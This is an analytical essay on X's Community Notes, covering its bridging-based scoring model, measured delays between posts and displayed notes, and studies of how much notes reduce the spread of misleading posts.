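# How late Community Notes arrive, and what the delay shows about continuous public input on AI behavior

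## How a Community Note is written, rated and shown

Community Notes lets volunteers on the social network X, formerly Twitter, write short explanatory notes on posts they consider misleading. These volunteers, whom X calls contributors, also rate one another's notes. X shows a note to everyone under the post only once contributors who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. Researchers call this kind of scoring bridging-based because it rewards agreement between people with different viewpoints rather than a simple majority.

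Such agreement takes time to collect, while a post on X spreads within hours. A note that is accurate and acceptable to people on every side can still arrive after most of the post's readers have seen it. One can measure how often this happens, and how much accuracy is lost by speeding the process up.

Some people who work on AI governance propose using the same method to set norms for AI behavior, meaning rules on how an AI system should act in a class of cases. Members of the public would continuously propose and rate rules, and those with support across viewpoints would take effect. If this support always comes slowly, the rules could lag behind the systems they are meant to govern. Community Notes has run for more than five years, and because X publishes the algorithm and the data, outsiders can check how long agreement takes there.

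### From Birdwatch to Community Notes

Twitter opened the program as a pilot in the United States on January 25, 2021, under the name Birdwatch. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the paper in which Twitter's team set out the scoring algorithm, reports that in the first 45 weeks 2,558 people wrote 15,368 notes on 10,321 tweets, and 7,544 people rated notes. At first only participants saw the notes. In 2022 Twitter announced that more users in the United States would start to see the helpful ones in the coming weeks, and from October everyone in the country could. Twitter renamed the program Community Notes in November 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought the company, and extended it to other countries.

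For its first four and a half years, the program accepted notes only from people. X admitted the first AI writer on September 2, 2025, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs the program. AI writers can propose notes but cannot rate them, and their notes go through the same raters and algorithm as notes written by people.

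### The life of a note

Writing a Community Note requires at least six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record under the platform's rules, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026). New contributors start by rating other people's notes. They gain points when their ratings match the verdict a note eventually receives and lose points when they do not. Once they have five points, they may write notes.

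The contributor writes a short text and answers a few multiple-choice questions about what is wrong with the post. Every note starts with the status Needs More Ratings, and at this stage only contributors can see it.

Contributors then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons for their choice. X gives them a tab of posts whose notes lack ratings and also sends them notifications. According to *Needs Your Help ranking*, a page of the Community Notes guide as of 2024, X designed the tab to make it more likely that people with diverse perspectives rate each note. In the pilot, however, Wojcik and colleagues found that contributors made a large majority of their notes and ratings on tweets they came across during normal use of Twitter, so people who followed a tweet's author were much more likely to rate a note on it. If the same holds today, a note on a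 post that circulates mainly among people of one political leaning will mainly reach raters of that leaning. This matters for the delay because of how notes are scored.

A note needs at least five ratings before it can receive any verdict. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, notes generally needed at least ten ratings to be marked helpful and displayed, and five to be marked not helpful. Of the notes still at Needs More Ratings, 54% had fewer than ten, so they had effectively no chance of appearing, whatever their quality. Ratings were also scarce in the pilot, when the median note received four.

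If a note reaches helpful status (X's full label is "Currently Rated Helpful"), X shows it to all users directly beneath the post, with no click required. If it reaches "Currently Rated Not Helpful", it stays out of public view. Most notes get neither verdict and stay at "Needs More Ratings". In Miller and colleagues' data, only 10.4% of human-written notes became helpful and 9.0% became not helpful, which leaves about four in five unresolved, even after excluding notes that had fewer than ten ratings and no verdict. Contributors can also write notes arguing that a post is not misleading, but *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) points out that X never displays these, however well they score.

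X also delays notes deliberately, to reduce the number that appear briefly and then vanish. Under the rules X set out in its guide in March 2025, a note that meets the standard for helpful status waits at least 30 minutes before it appears, so that more ratings can come in. During that time, a separate statistical model estimates whether the note is likely to lose that status. If it is, the wait can last up to 180 minutes.

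Some notes disappear after they are shown, because a note's status can change until X locks it two weeks after the note's creation. Columbia Journalism Review followed a note that disputed a claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine under the guise of vitamin B shots. A contributor proposed the note on the day of the post, and it reached helpful status about three hours later. The operator of a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers then asked them to rate the note not helpful. After about a day it fell back to Needs More Ratings, so users who saw the post on the second day saw it without the note. This suggests that the campaign worked, though a note can also lose its status through ordinary ratings that come in late.

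### The scoring model

The pilot began with a simple rule: a note qualified if 84% of its ratings were helpful. A group that outnumbers its opponents among the raters can meet such a rule by itself, and researchers warned early on that it was open to coordinated abuse. Twitter's team replaced it with matrix factorization, a technique that recommender systems use to predict which films or products a person will like. The input is a large table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. Most cells are empty, since any one person rates only a few notes. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. The algorithm looks for a handful of numbers per rater and per note that reproduce the filled cells as closely as possible. Wojcik and colleagues predict the rating that rater *u* gives to note *n* as

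$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

where

- $\mu$ is the global mean, the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful;
- $i_u$ is the rater intercept, which captures how lenient this particular rater is;
- $i_n$ is the note intercept, the helpfulness that remains once the model has accounted for the raters' leniency and viewpoints;
- $f_u$ is the rater factor, a number that places the rater on a scale of viewpoints;
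- $f_n$ is the note factor, which places the note on the same scale.

The last term is large and positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of the scale, and negative when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm works out the scale from the ratings alone, without being told who is left-wing or right-wing. Two people who keep rating the same notes in the same way end up with similar factors. Community Notes keeps only the note intercept, as a single score for everybody, whereas a film service would use the whole prediction to recommend something to one person.

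To find the numbers, the algorithm minimizes the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on the size of the numbers themselves. With $e_{un}$ for the gap between the rating that a person gave and the rating that the model predicts, the total to be minimized, summed over all ratings given, is

$$\sum_{u,n} \left[\, e_{un}^2 + \lambda_f\,(f_n^2 + f_u^2) + \lambda_i\,(\mu^2 + i_n^2 + i_u^2) \,\right]$$

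In the 2022 version, $\lambda_i$ was 0.15 and $\lambda_f$ was 0.03, so the algorithm penalized a large intercept five times as heavily as an equally large factor. It therefore explains as much of the ratings as it can by viewpoint before it raises a note's intercept. The team chose this deliberately because they thought showing a bad note was a greater risk, to the community and to Twitter's reputation, than leaving a good one hidden. They accepted that more good notes would stay hidden as a result. A note became helpful if its intercept was at least 0.40 and not helpful if it was −0.08 or lower. Anything in between stayed at Needs More Ratings.

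The algorithm then runs a second time with fewer raters. It drops people whose earlier ratings agreed too seldom with the eventual verdicts (the minimum was 66% in 2022) and people whose own notes had scored badly. In the pilot data, these filters removed roughly half of all raters and half of all ratings. Under the 2024 version of *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page of the Community Notes guide, a newcomer's ratings do not count until that person has made at least ten. A note can therefore collect ratings for some time without its status changing.

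X has since added much to this core, including separate models for particular topics. But according to the guide as of March 2025, matrix factorization still determined the final status of every note.

### Two camps of raters

To illustrate the formula, suppose raters fall into two camps, A with a factor of +1 and B with a factor of −1, the global mean is 0.5, and nobody is unusually strict or lenient. With those values fixed, we can calculate the note factor and intercept that minimize the loss for any pattern of ratings. The last column of the table applies the 2022 cut-offs.

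| Ratings on the note | Share helpful | Note factor | Note intercept | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 from A helpful, 5 from B not helpful | 50% | 0.49 | 0.00 | Needs More Ratings |
| 17 from A helpful, 3 from B not helpful | 85% | 0.48 | 0.02 | Needs More Ratings |
| 10 from A helpful, none from B | 100% | 0.41 | 0.08 | Needs More Ratings |
| 9 from A and 1 from B, all helpful | 100% | 0.11 | 0.36 | Needs More Ratings |
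| 8 from A and 2 from B, all helpful | 100% | 0.05 | 0.41 | Helpful |
| 5 from A and 5 from B, all helpful | 100% | 0.00 | 0.43 | Helpful |

For the note that camp A rates helpful and camp B rates unhelpful, a factor of 0.49 gives a predicted rating of about 0.99 for a rater in A and about 0.01 for a rater in B, almost exactly the ratings they gave. Viewpoint explains nearly all of the variation in the ratings, so the note's intercept stays close to zero. This holds even if camp A is much larger. The note with 17 helpful ratings out of 20 would have passed the pilot's old 84% rule, but its intercept is close to zero.

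The note with ten helpful ratings, all from camp A, is the one relevant to delay. Nobody has objected to it, but the ratings would look the same whether the note is good or people in camp A just happen to like it. The model penalizes intercepts more heavily than factors, so the best fit attributes five sixths of the approval to viewpoint, and the intercept reaches only 0.08. Another hundred helpful ratings from camp A would leave it there. Only ratings from camp B can show which explanation is right. If one of the ten helpful ratings came from camp B, the intercept would be 0.36, and if two did, it would pass the threshold. If those two raters had instead said "not helpful", the intercept would be about 0.01.

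However enthusiastic the first raters are, the algorithm cannot mark a note helpful early without abandoning its test for agreement across sides. A note's speed therefore depends less on how many people rate it than on how soon the first few ratings arrive from the side that is less likely to see the post, or less inclined to rate a note on it. On a divisive subject, those people may also refuse to endorse the note. In their review of earlier research, Mohammadi and colleagues report that accurate notes are less likely to reach helpful status on more polarizing content, such as national elections.

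The exact crossing point in the table depends on the numbers assumed. Real raters spread along a continuous scale rather than forming two blocks, and the algorithm has to estimate their positions from the same sparse ratings it uses to judge the notes. With few ratings, an estimate can easily be wrong, which is a reason to wait even after both sides have begun to rate.

Before the wide release, Twitter tested whether the wait leads to better notes. In December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 7,387 Twitter users, showing some of them potentially misleading tweets alone and others the same tweets with a note. Compared with people who saw no note, those who saw notes picked by the old 84% rule were 22% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim, and those who saw notes picked by matrix factorization were 41% less likely. Democrats rated the bridging-based selection about three percentage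 points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans rated it about ten points more helpful.

The comparison probably overstates how well the chosen algorithm performs, because Twitter used this same survey to choose it from eight candidates. In a new survey of 15,935 users in April 2022, using new notes, agreement fell by 26%. That sample included notes that had scored somewhat below the threshold for public display, so weaker notes may partly explain why the reduction was smaller than in the first survey.

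## How long notes take and where the hours go

Waiting for raters from the other camp is one part of a longer delay. Before anyone can rate a note, a contributor has to come across the post and write one. The total delay, from the publication of a post to the display of a helpful note under it, is the sum of the two:

$$\text{total delay} = \text{writing delay} + \text{rating delay}$$

The writing delay runs from the post to the submission of the note. The rating delay runs from the submission to the verdict.

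Published figures for how long a note takes range from about five hours to two weeks, mostly because they measure different intervals. Independent studies that timed from the publication of the post to the display of the note put the median between 14 and 18 hours.

### What each study timed

Two studies measured the time from a post's publication to the display of a note on it. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, gathered 237,677 English-language posts on which contributors had written notes, and measured the delay for those with a displayed note. The posts date from October 6, 2022, when X opened notes to the general public, to June 11, 2024. De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, measured the delay in *The trust-consensus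 paradox* for English-language posts with visible notes from March 2024 to March 2025.

Razuvayevskaya and colleagues used X's public records of notes written between January 2023 and May 2025. They measured the time from a post to its first helpful note, and also the length of the rating stage alone. They counted only notes that were rated helpful or not helpful when X locked their status, so their figures exclude notes that appeared for a while and then returned to Needs More Ratings.

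Two papers time the writing stage separately. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies 1,841 misleading posts that had received notes. *Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that writes notes on health claims. As background, it reports delays for 6,336 human-written health notes with a verdict, using data up to October 2025.

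The shortest figure is X's own median for the first days of the Israel-Hamas conflict in October 2023. The longest is an average for early 2025, from a study of X's whole public dataset by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA).

| Source | Period | Sample | From | To | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuai and colleagues | Oct 2022–June 2024 | English posts with a displayed note | post | display | 61.4 h | 18.1 h |
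| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Jan 2023–May 2025 | posts with a helpful note | post | first helpful note | 65.7 h | 15.3 h |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | March 2024–March 2025 | English posts with a visible note | post | display | – | 15.6 h |
| X | Oct 2023 | notes from the first days of the conflict | post | display | – | about 5 h |
| Zhang and colleagues | – | 1,841 misleading posts | post | first note submitted | – | 9.7 h |
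| Fu and colleagues | to Oct 2025 | health notes with a verdict | post | first note submitted | – | 6.1–7.1 h |
| Fu and colleagues | to Oct 2025 | health notes with a verdict | submission | verdict | – | 6.4–7.3 h |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Jan 2023–May 2025 | helpful notes | submission | helpful status | 21.7 h | 6.2 h |
| Razuvayevskaya and colleagues | Jan 2023–May 2025 | not helpful notes | submission | not helpful status | 43.7 h | 5.0 h |
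| DDIA | early 2025 | published notes | submission | "published in a definite way" | 14 days | – |

The ranges for health notes cover posts with text only, text with an image, and text with a video. The kind of post made little difference.

### Why the figures differ

The mean time from post to display is 61.4 hours, more than three times the median of 18.1, because a minority of notes arrive very late. The median is therefore the better guide to the usual delay. Chuai and colleagues report that 75.9% of helpful notes appeared within 36 hours. If those hours run from the post, the slowest quarter must have averaged more than a week to bring the mean up to 61.4 hours, since half of the notes took at most 18.1 hours and another 25.9% took at most 36.

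The median writing delay and the median rating delay need not add up to the median total delay. For example, if three notes have writing delays of 1, 2 and 30 hours and rating delays of 20, 3 and 1 hours, their total delays are 21, 5 and 31 hours. The median writing delay is 2 hours and the median rating delay is 3, but the median total is 21. Means do add up, so the mean writing delay of 11 hours and the mean rating delay of 8 give the mean total of 19. Subtracting the median rating delay of 6.2 hours from the median total of 15.3 therefore leaves 9.1 hours, which is not necessarily the typical writing delay.

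Subtracting the mean rating time from the mean total in Razuvayevskaya and colleagues leaves about 44 hours for writing, or two thirds of the total. This is rough, because the total counts only the first helpful note on each post, while the rating time covers all helpful notes. The medians suggest a more even split, with writing and rating each taking six to seven and a half hours on health posts. Both can be true if most of the very long delays occur before anyone writes a note. That is plausible, because X locks a note's status after two weeks, which limits the rating stage, while a contributor can write a note on a post that is months old.

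The measured delay also depends on which note a study times. Zhang and colleagues time the first note on a post, as do Fu and colleagues, but that note may not be the one that is eventually shown to readers. Posts in Chuai and colleagues' data had an average of 1.87 notes. If the first note fails and a later one is shown, readers have waited longer than the delay to the first note suggests.

X's figure of about five hours is much lower than the others, perhaps because contributors pay unusual attention to a war in its first days. X may also have calculated the figure within days of the posts, too early to count notes that took a week to appear. The figure would be even lower if X had included the tens of thousands of notes that appeared within minutes because the post reused an image or video that already had a note. Contributors had already written and rated these notes for an earlier post,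 so the notes skipped almost the whole delay.

The widely repeated two-week figure is very unlikely to be the time a note takes to go live, although *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published* (Chopra, 2025), an AFP report that Fortune carried, presented it that way. Because of the two-week lock, 14 days is about the longest a note can take to reach helpful status, so an average of 14 days would mean that nearly every published note got there at the last moment. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues report a mean of 21.7 hours for what should be the same step.

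DDIA probably measured the time until a note's status locked, which would fit its phrase "published in a definite way". That would also explain why its average for 2022 was more than 100 days. X introduced the lock in January 2023 and immediately applied it to older notes, so many notes from 2022 would have received a final status only months after submission. DDIA doesn't say which timestamp it used, so this is an inference, but I would not use the 14 days as a measure of how long readers wait.

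It is harder to tell whether notes have become faster or slower over the years. De la Fuente and colleagues suggest that the delay may have grown, because their median of 15.6 hours is longer than the 14.3 hours that an earlier study found for December 2022 to 2023. But Chuai and colleagues found 18.1 hours for a period that largely overlaps with the earlier study's. That difference of almost four hours is about three times the supposed increase, so the safest reading is that the median stayed at around 15 hours from late 2022 to early 2025.

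### From the post to a written note

Some readers object to a misleading post almost at once. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,225,260 direct replies to the 1,841 posts in their study and looked for "fact-checking comments", which they define as replies that challenge the post and give a specific reason or some evidence, such as that a photo is from another year. Just saying "This is fake" does not count. They had a large language model label 50,000 replies, then used those labels to train a smaller model, which classified the full set and marked 15.1% of the replies as fact-checking.

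The median time to the first fact-checking reply was 0.1 hours (six minutes), compared with 9.7 hours to the first note. In 99.4% of cases, the reply came before anyone had submitted a note. By the time a note typically arrived, posts had collected a mean of 70 fact-checking replies and a median of 15.5.

The six-minute figure is less reliable than it looks. The classifier agreed with human labels 91% of the time on a test set of just 100 replies. The average post in the sample had about 1,200 replies, so the classifier will soon flag one by mistake, whether or not anyone has corrected the claim. Zhang and colleagues also applied it to 100 posts that had no notes and no requests for one, and 79% of those also received a flagged reply within two hours. The misleading posts differ in the number of flagged replies they received. At the 9.7-hour mark, posts without notes had an average of 8.6.

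A stricter test in the same paper counts only replies that link to a fact-checking website. There were 1,734 of these, on 359 of the posts. About half (49.8%) came before the first note, and another 30% came after a contributor had submitted a note but before X displayed one. So on a good share of these posts, someone had replied with a usable source before X displayed a note.

Much of the time before a note is written must pass after ordinary readers have objected to the post but before a contributor decides to write one. Anyone can reply to a post, but only enrolled contributors who have earned the right can write notes, and few of them write many. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that the most active 10% of authors wrote 58% of all notes, and the top 1% wrote 28%. A post that doesn't reach one of these people may wait a long time for a note.

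Note writers also have to find a source, which X has required since October 2023, and in the first hours of a news event there may be nothing reliable to cite. The drafting itself can be quick, since Fu and colleagues' system produces a candidate note in under two minutes on average.

### From a written note to a verdict

After a contributor submits a note, other contributors have to see it, and many notes fail at this stage. According to DDIA, 8% of English-language notes from 2024 received no ratings, and the share rose to 17% in early 2025. Contributors were submitting notes faster than others could rate them. Some of the newest notes may have received ratings after DDIA downloaded the data in March 2025, so the true increase is probably smaller.

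A note needs ratings from both camps. The figures in the table do not separate the wait for any ratings from the wait for ratings across the divide, but a small review by de la Fuente and colleagues shows how much the latter can matter. In their analysis of the 2024 US elections, they examined the 25 proposed notes with the most votes. They judged 11 of these accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published two. These notes already had so many ratings that more attention would hardly have helped them. The sample is tiny and the judgments are the researchers' own, but the result is what we would expect from the scoring model.

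Whether unhelpful notes take longer than helpful ones to reach a verdict depends on whether one compares means or medians. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues conclude that unhelpful notes take longer, and the means support this, at 43.7 hours for unhelpful notes and 21.7 for helpful ones. But the median is shorter for unhelpful notes, at 5.0 hours against 6.2. Raters seem to reject a typical unhelpful note slightly faster than they approve a typical helpful one, while a minority of unhelpful notes take days.

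### Scoring runs and the holding period

Ratings have no effect until X's system recalculates the scores. In 2024 X rebuilt this step and called the result Lightning Notes. Engadget's *X is trying to make Community Notes faster with ‘lightning notes’* reported that a note could then appear less than 20 minutes after the post. Social Media Today quotes X's record times as 14 minutes 33 seconds after the note was written and 18 minutes 20 seconds after the post. If both records belong to the same note, its author finished writing it less than four minutes after the post. Social Media Today also reports that notes generally took an hour or more before the change.

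X published its fastest cases rather than a typical one, but these records give some indication of how often scoring runs. For a note to go live within 14 and a half minutes of its submission, X must have computed its score at least once in that time. Scoring at that pace accounts for only a few minutes of a typical six-hour rating delay, and it cannot help a note that is still waiting for raters. That may be why the rebuild had little visible effect on the medians. De la Fuente and colleagues' sample, most of which is from 2024, has about the same median as the samples that reach back to 2023.

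X then added a wait at the end of the process, which it calls status stabilization. The wait began on December 12, 2024, according to X's change log. Until early March 2025, only notes that X's statistical model flagged as unstable had to wait, and for no more than 30 minutes. On March 3, 2025, X introduced the minimum wait of 30 minutes for every note and raised the maximum to 180 minutes. It also made the model stricter, raising the limit on the share of notes it could delay that went on to keep their helpful status from 25% to 60%. During the wait, X shows the note as a preview so that more people rate it.

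Two weeks later X relaxed the rule slightly, so that a note is released as soon as the model predicts it will keep its status, even if the full 180 minutes have not passed. The model uses the split of ratings among raters on one side of the viewpoint scale (a factor above 0.3), on the other side (below −0.3) and in between. After the change it also uses ratings of other notes on the same post and whether ratings arrived in bursts. A separate rule from the same week gives notes on certain topics extra time if the scoring model for that topic has too few ratings for a confident result.

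Under these rules, no note can match the record of 14 and a half minutes. The holding period equals 8% to 48% of the median rating delay of 6.2 hours. Most of the delays in the table predate it. De la Fuente and colleagues' sample ends 16 days after the new minimum took effect, and Razuvayevskaya and colleagues' sample ends less than three months after. If nothing else changed, current delays would be somewhat longer than their figures.

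According to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, criticism of the program's slowness led X to announce a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025. The samples in the table all end before then, so they don't capture any change the pilot may have made.

### Late notes do worse

Notes that contributors write late also take longer to reach helpful status, and a smaller share of them reach it. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues sorted notes into three-hour groups by the delay between the post and the writing of the note. For each group, they calculated the average time to helpful status and the share of notes that reached it. The writing delay had a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.86 with the time to helpful status and −0.51 with the share of helpful notes. This measure is 1 if two quantities always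 rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises.

Lateness could plausibly cause a note to fail, because contributors can only rate notes they come across. A typical post gets half of its reposts within about six hours, so a note written on the second day gets only the attention that remains. X has a tab that lists posts whose notes lack ratings, which should partly offset this.

But other things could produce the same pattern:

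- Some claims are hard to check. Contributors would need longer to write about them, and raters would need longer to agree.
- Some posts never attract much attention. It takes longer for a potential note writer to find them, and their notes get fewer ratings whenever they arrive.
- A late note may be the second or third on its post. If readers can already see a good one, raters have little reason to bother with another.

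Another result in the same paper shows how misleading such comparisons can be. A published note appeared on 13.9% of posts where at least one contributor had objected that no note was needed, but on only 4.9% of posts without such an objection. This is probably because popular posts attract more objections, notes and ratings, not because objections help notes get published. Differences in attention could easily explain the link between lateness and failure too.

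Grouping the notes makes the correlation look stronger than it is for individual notes. Averaging all the notes written in the same three hours removes most of the variation between them, so the correlation across groups can be 0.86 even if the relationship is weak for individual notes. Rank correlations also don't show how many percentage points a note loses with each hour.

Comparing early and late notes on the same post would be more informative, since it would hold the claim and the audience fixed. An experiment in which X randomly varied how soon it showed new notes to raters would be better still. If lateness itself causes notes to fail, writing them faster would bring more of them to readers, and sooner. If difficulty explains most of the failures, a note on a hard question will still get stuck in rating even if someone writes it within minutes.

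### Notes that never get a verdict

The delays above cover only notes that reached a verdict, which are a small minority. In the full dataset that Razuvayevskaya and colleagues downloaded in July 2025, raters had agreed to publish or reject 11.5% of notes, and the other 88.5% were still at Needs More Ratings. Miller and colleagues' figure of roughly one in five is higher because they excluded notes that had fewer than ten ratings and no verdict. Health notes reach a verdict about as often as the rest. Fu and colleagues found that 13.1% of 48,295 health notes had a verdict and 10.1% had helpful status.

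One post can have several notes, so readers' experience depends on the resolution rate for posts. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues do not give this rate, but we can calculate it from their counts. Of 1,275,069 posts on which someone had written a note, 134,060 (10.5%) had at least one published note.

The median delay of 15.3 hours is only for posts that eventually got a helpful note. Of all posts with a proposed note, only about 5% had a visible one within 15.3 hours, and nearly 90% never got one. (The 5% is approximate because the timing data covers a slightly shorter period than the counts.) The whole group has no median delay, because fewer than half of the posts ever get a visible note.

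Some of the other posts go without a displayed note for good reason. Some proposed notes are bad, and X never displays notes that argue the post is fine. Contributors also often disagree about whether a post is misleading. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that when a post had more than one note, the note writers contradicted each other on this question about 69% of the time. When no note appears in such cases, the system may be working as X designed it. Still, the review of election notes shows that some accurate and necessary notes never appear.

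The share of English notes that reach helpful status has also been falling, from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, according to DDIA, while the Spanish share rose from 3.6% to 7.1%. Some notes from the last two weeks of DDIA's data could still have reached helpful status later, but this can explain only a small part of the drop, because most notes that succeed do so within a day.

If a program's median delay holds steady while its success rate halves, the program has become less useful to readers, but the delay figures alone would not show this. The median could even improve because slow notes stopped succeeding altogether, leaving only the fast ones in the calculation.

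### Hurricanes Helene and Milton

Delays in an emergency can differ greatly from typical ones. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton hit the United States in the fall of 2024, false claims about the storms spread on X, and some hindered relief work. De la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 high-engagement posts with false or harmful claims, which together had more than 111 million views. Only five of the posts (10%) had a visible note. The researchers report that those notes took 46 hours to appear, which they call an average in their summary and a median in the main text. Either figure would be imprecise with only five notes.

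Of the other 45 posts, half had at least one proposed note that had not received enough helpful ratings. The rest apparently had no proposed note. The two stages of the delay, writing and rating, therefore each accounted for about 22 posts. Missing sources can explain only part of the delay, because the US Federal Emergency Management Agency had set up a page to debunk rumors about the storms.

Notes could disappear even after they were displayed. An influencer with more than 100,000 followers, who had called Hurricane Milton a "manufactured weather event", asked their audience to vote against the note on one of their posts. Within an hour the note received a surge of unhelpful ratings, and X's system removed it.

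The same researchers also looked at 50 posts with false claims about the identity of the man who shot at Donald Trump on July 13, 2024. Just over 20% had a visible note. Among the others, almost 15% had a proposed note that had not become visible. About two thirds of the whole sample had no proposed note at all. The main problem in this case was that contributors had not written notes, so faster rating would have helped little.

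Both samples consist of popular posts that the researchers judged to be false, so they don't show how the program does on an average post. But they include posts that never got a note, which X's figure of about five hours for the Israel-Hamas conflict leaves out. X's method would exclude 45 of the 50 hurricane posts.

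## How much of a post's spread happens before its note appears

A note can only slow the spread that happens after it appears. How much spread remains by then depends on how fast the post spreads. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) measured this speed in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* for 237,180 English-language posts on which contributors had written notes. The paper, published in *Nature Communications* in May 2026, is the journal version of the group's 2024 preprint and uses nearly the same posts. The researchers counted each post's reposts over its first 36 hours and calculated its half-life, the age at which half of those reposts had been made.

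Posts that got a displayed note had an average half-life of 6.25 hours. The median delay before a note appeared was 18.1 hours, or almost three half-lives. Only 13.5% of helpful notes appeared within 5.75 hours, and the fastest took about an hour and a quarter.

Renault, Restrepo-Amariles and Troussel-Clément (2024), in *Collaboratively Adding Context to Social Media Posts*, found that posts from December 2022 to December 2023 spread at a similar speed. Posts whose notes still had the status Needs More Ratings got half of their reposts within 5 hours and 80% within 16. Both studies counted reposts only for the first 36 hours, so posts must take somewhat longer to reach half of their lifetime reposts.

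### What a note does once readers can see it

Simply comparing posts with and without notes would give the wrong answer, because popular posts attract more note writers and raters. In the preprint, Chuai and colleagues report that posts with a displayed note had a median of 432 reposts, while the rest had a median of 258.

The researchers use a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change over time. They pair each post that got a note with one that did not but looked about equally likely to get one, based on the author's followers, account age and verification, and the post's length, topic, sentiment and media. They assign the post without a note an imaginary one, timed to the age at which the other post got its real note. For both groups, they then compare reposts in the few hours before the note with reposts in the 12 hours after it.

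Suppose a post was getting 40 reposts an hour before its note and 12 an hour afterwards, while its pair went from 10 to 8. The pair lost 20%, so without the note the first post would have dropped to about 32. It got 12, which is 62.5% fewer. The actual model does this for all pairs at once, on a logarithmic scale:

$$\log E[\text{reposts}_{it}] = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D_i + \beta_2 A_t + \beta_3 (D_i \times A_t) + \beta_4\,\text{age}_{it} + \mu_i$$

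Here $D_i$ is 1 if post *i* got a note, $A_t$ is 1 after the note appears, and $\mu_i$ accounts for each post's own level of popularity. The note's proportional effect on reposts is $e^{\beta_3} - 1$. In the preprint $\beta_3$ was −0.969, and since $e^{-0.969}$ is 0.38, posts with notes got 62% fewer reposts than they would have without the notes.

The journal version changes the preprint's estimates slightly. Its baseline includes the last hour before the note, which the preprint left out.

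| | 2024 preprint | 2026 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts in the 12 hours after display | −62.0% | −61.2% |
| Reposts in the first hour after display | −38.6% | −36.3% |
| Reposts in the twelfth hour after display | −68.2% | −67.4% |
| All reposts over 36 hours | −15.3% | −14.9% |
| All reposts, if every note appeared at hour 2 | −53.1% | −52.3% |
| Odds that the author deletes the post | +103.4% | +94.3% |

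According to Chuai and colleagues, X's recommendation algorithm does not demote posts that have notes, so the drop in reposts must come from users' decisions. The drop probably grows over the first 12 hours because each repost shows the post to more people who could repost it. If a note makes each reader 30% less likely to repost, the first round of reposts falls by 30%. The second round falls by about half, because fewer people see the post and each of them is also 30% less likely to repost it.

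Late notes also have a weaker effect on the reposts still to come. In the preprint, notes that appeared 4 to 8 hours after the post cut later reposts by 68.0%, and those that appeared after 20 to 24 hours cut them by 46.1%. The coefficients for the three windows in between imply reductions of 62%, 61% and 56%.

### How far to trust the estimates

Even after pairing, the posts that later got a note were collecting about 3.6 times as many reposts as their pairs before any note appeared, going by the preprint's coefficients. The method allows for a difference in level, but it assumes that both groups would have slowed at the same rate without a note. If very popular posts slow faster, the estimated effect of the note would include some of that decline.

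In the preprint's placebo test, a second set of posts without notes stands in for the posts with notes. The estimated effect was close to zero, as it should be. But these stand-ins were only about 4% more popular than the posts they were compared with, so the test cannot show whether much more popular posts fade faster. Two other checks are more relevant. The ratio between the groups stayed almost constant in the hours before the note, and the journal version's result holds even if the groups diverge after the note by twice as much as they ever did before it.

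*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this problem by using a different method. The study followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 got a helpful note. It compared each post that got a note with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts without notes whose reposts, likes, replies and views had followed almost the same path until the note appeared. Any later difference between the two is the estimated effect of the note. Over the next 48 hours, posts with notes gained 46.1% fewer reposts and 44.1% fewer likes than their synthetic controls.

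That is less than 61%, but most of the difference seems to come from the periods studied. The preprint's monthly estimates rise from about 25% in the program's first two months to 70.5% in June 2024. For March to June 2023, the months that Slaughter and colleagues studied, its coefficients imply reductions of between 46% and 50%, almost the same as their result from a different method. Renault and colleagues, who studied posts mostly from 2023, find 49% with one method and 52% with another.

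PNAS issued a correction (*Correction for Slaughter et al*) to the synthetic-control study in March 2026, so some of the study's figures may have changed.

The only randomized evidence is Twitter's own A/B test from the pilot, in which people who could see notes liked and reposted misleading posts 25% to 34% less. The test measured individual decisions and left out the further effect of fewer people seeing the post. It was also run when notes may have been less persuasive. For both reasons, one would expect a smaller effect than in the later studies.

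### Why the total effect is small

The effect of a note on a post's whole spread is

$$\text{total reduction} = \text{effect after display} \times \text{share of spread still to come}$$

Slaughter and colleagues report how much a note reduces a post's spread after the note appears, and how much it reduces the post's total spread. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the share of the spread that was still to come when the note appeared.

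| | Effect after display | Total reduction | Share still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% | 25% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% | 30% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% | 32% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% | 41% |

By the time a note appeared, posts had received three quarters of the reposts and 59% of the views they would have had without it. The average post in this sample ended up with 2.73 million views, about 1.7 million before the note appeared and 1.0 million while it was showing.

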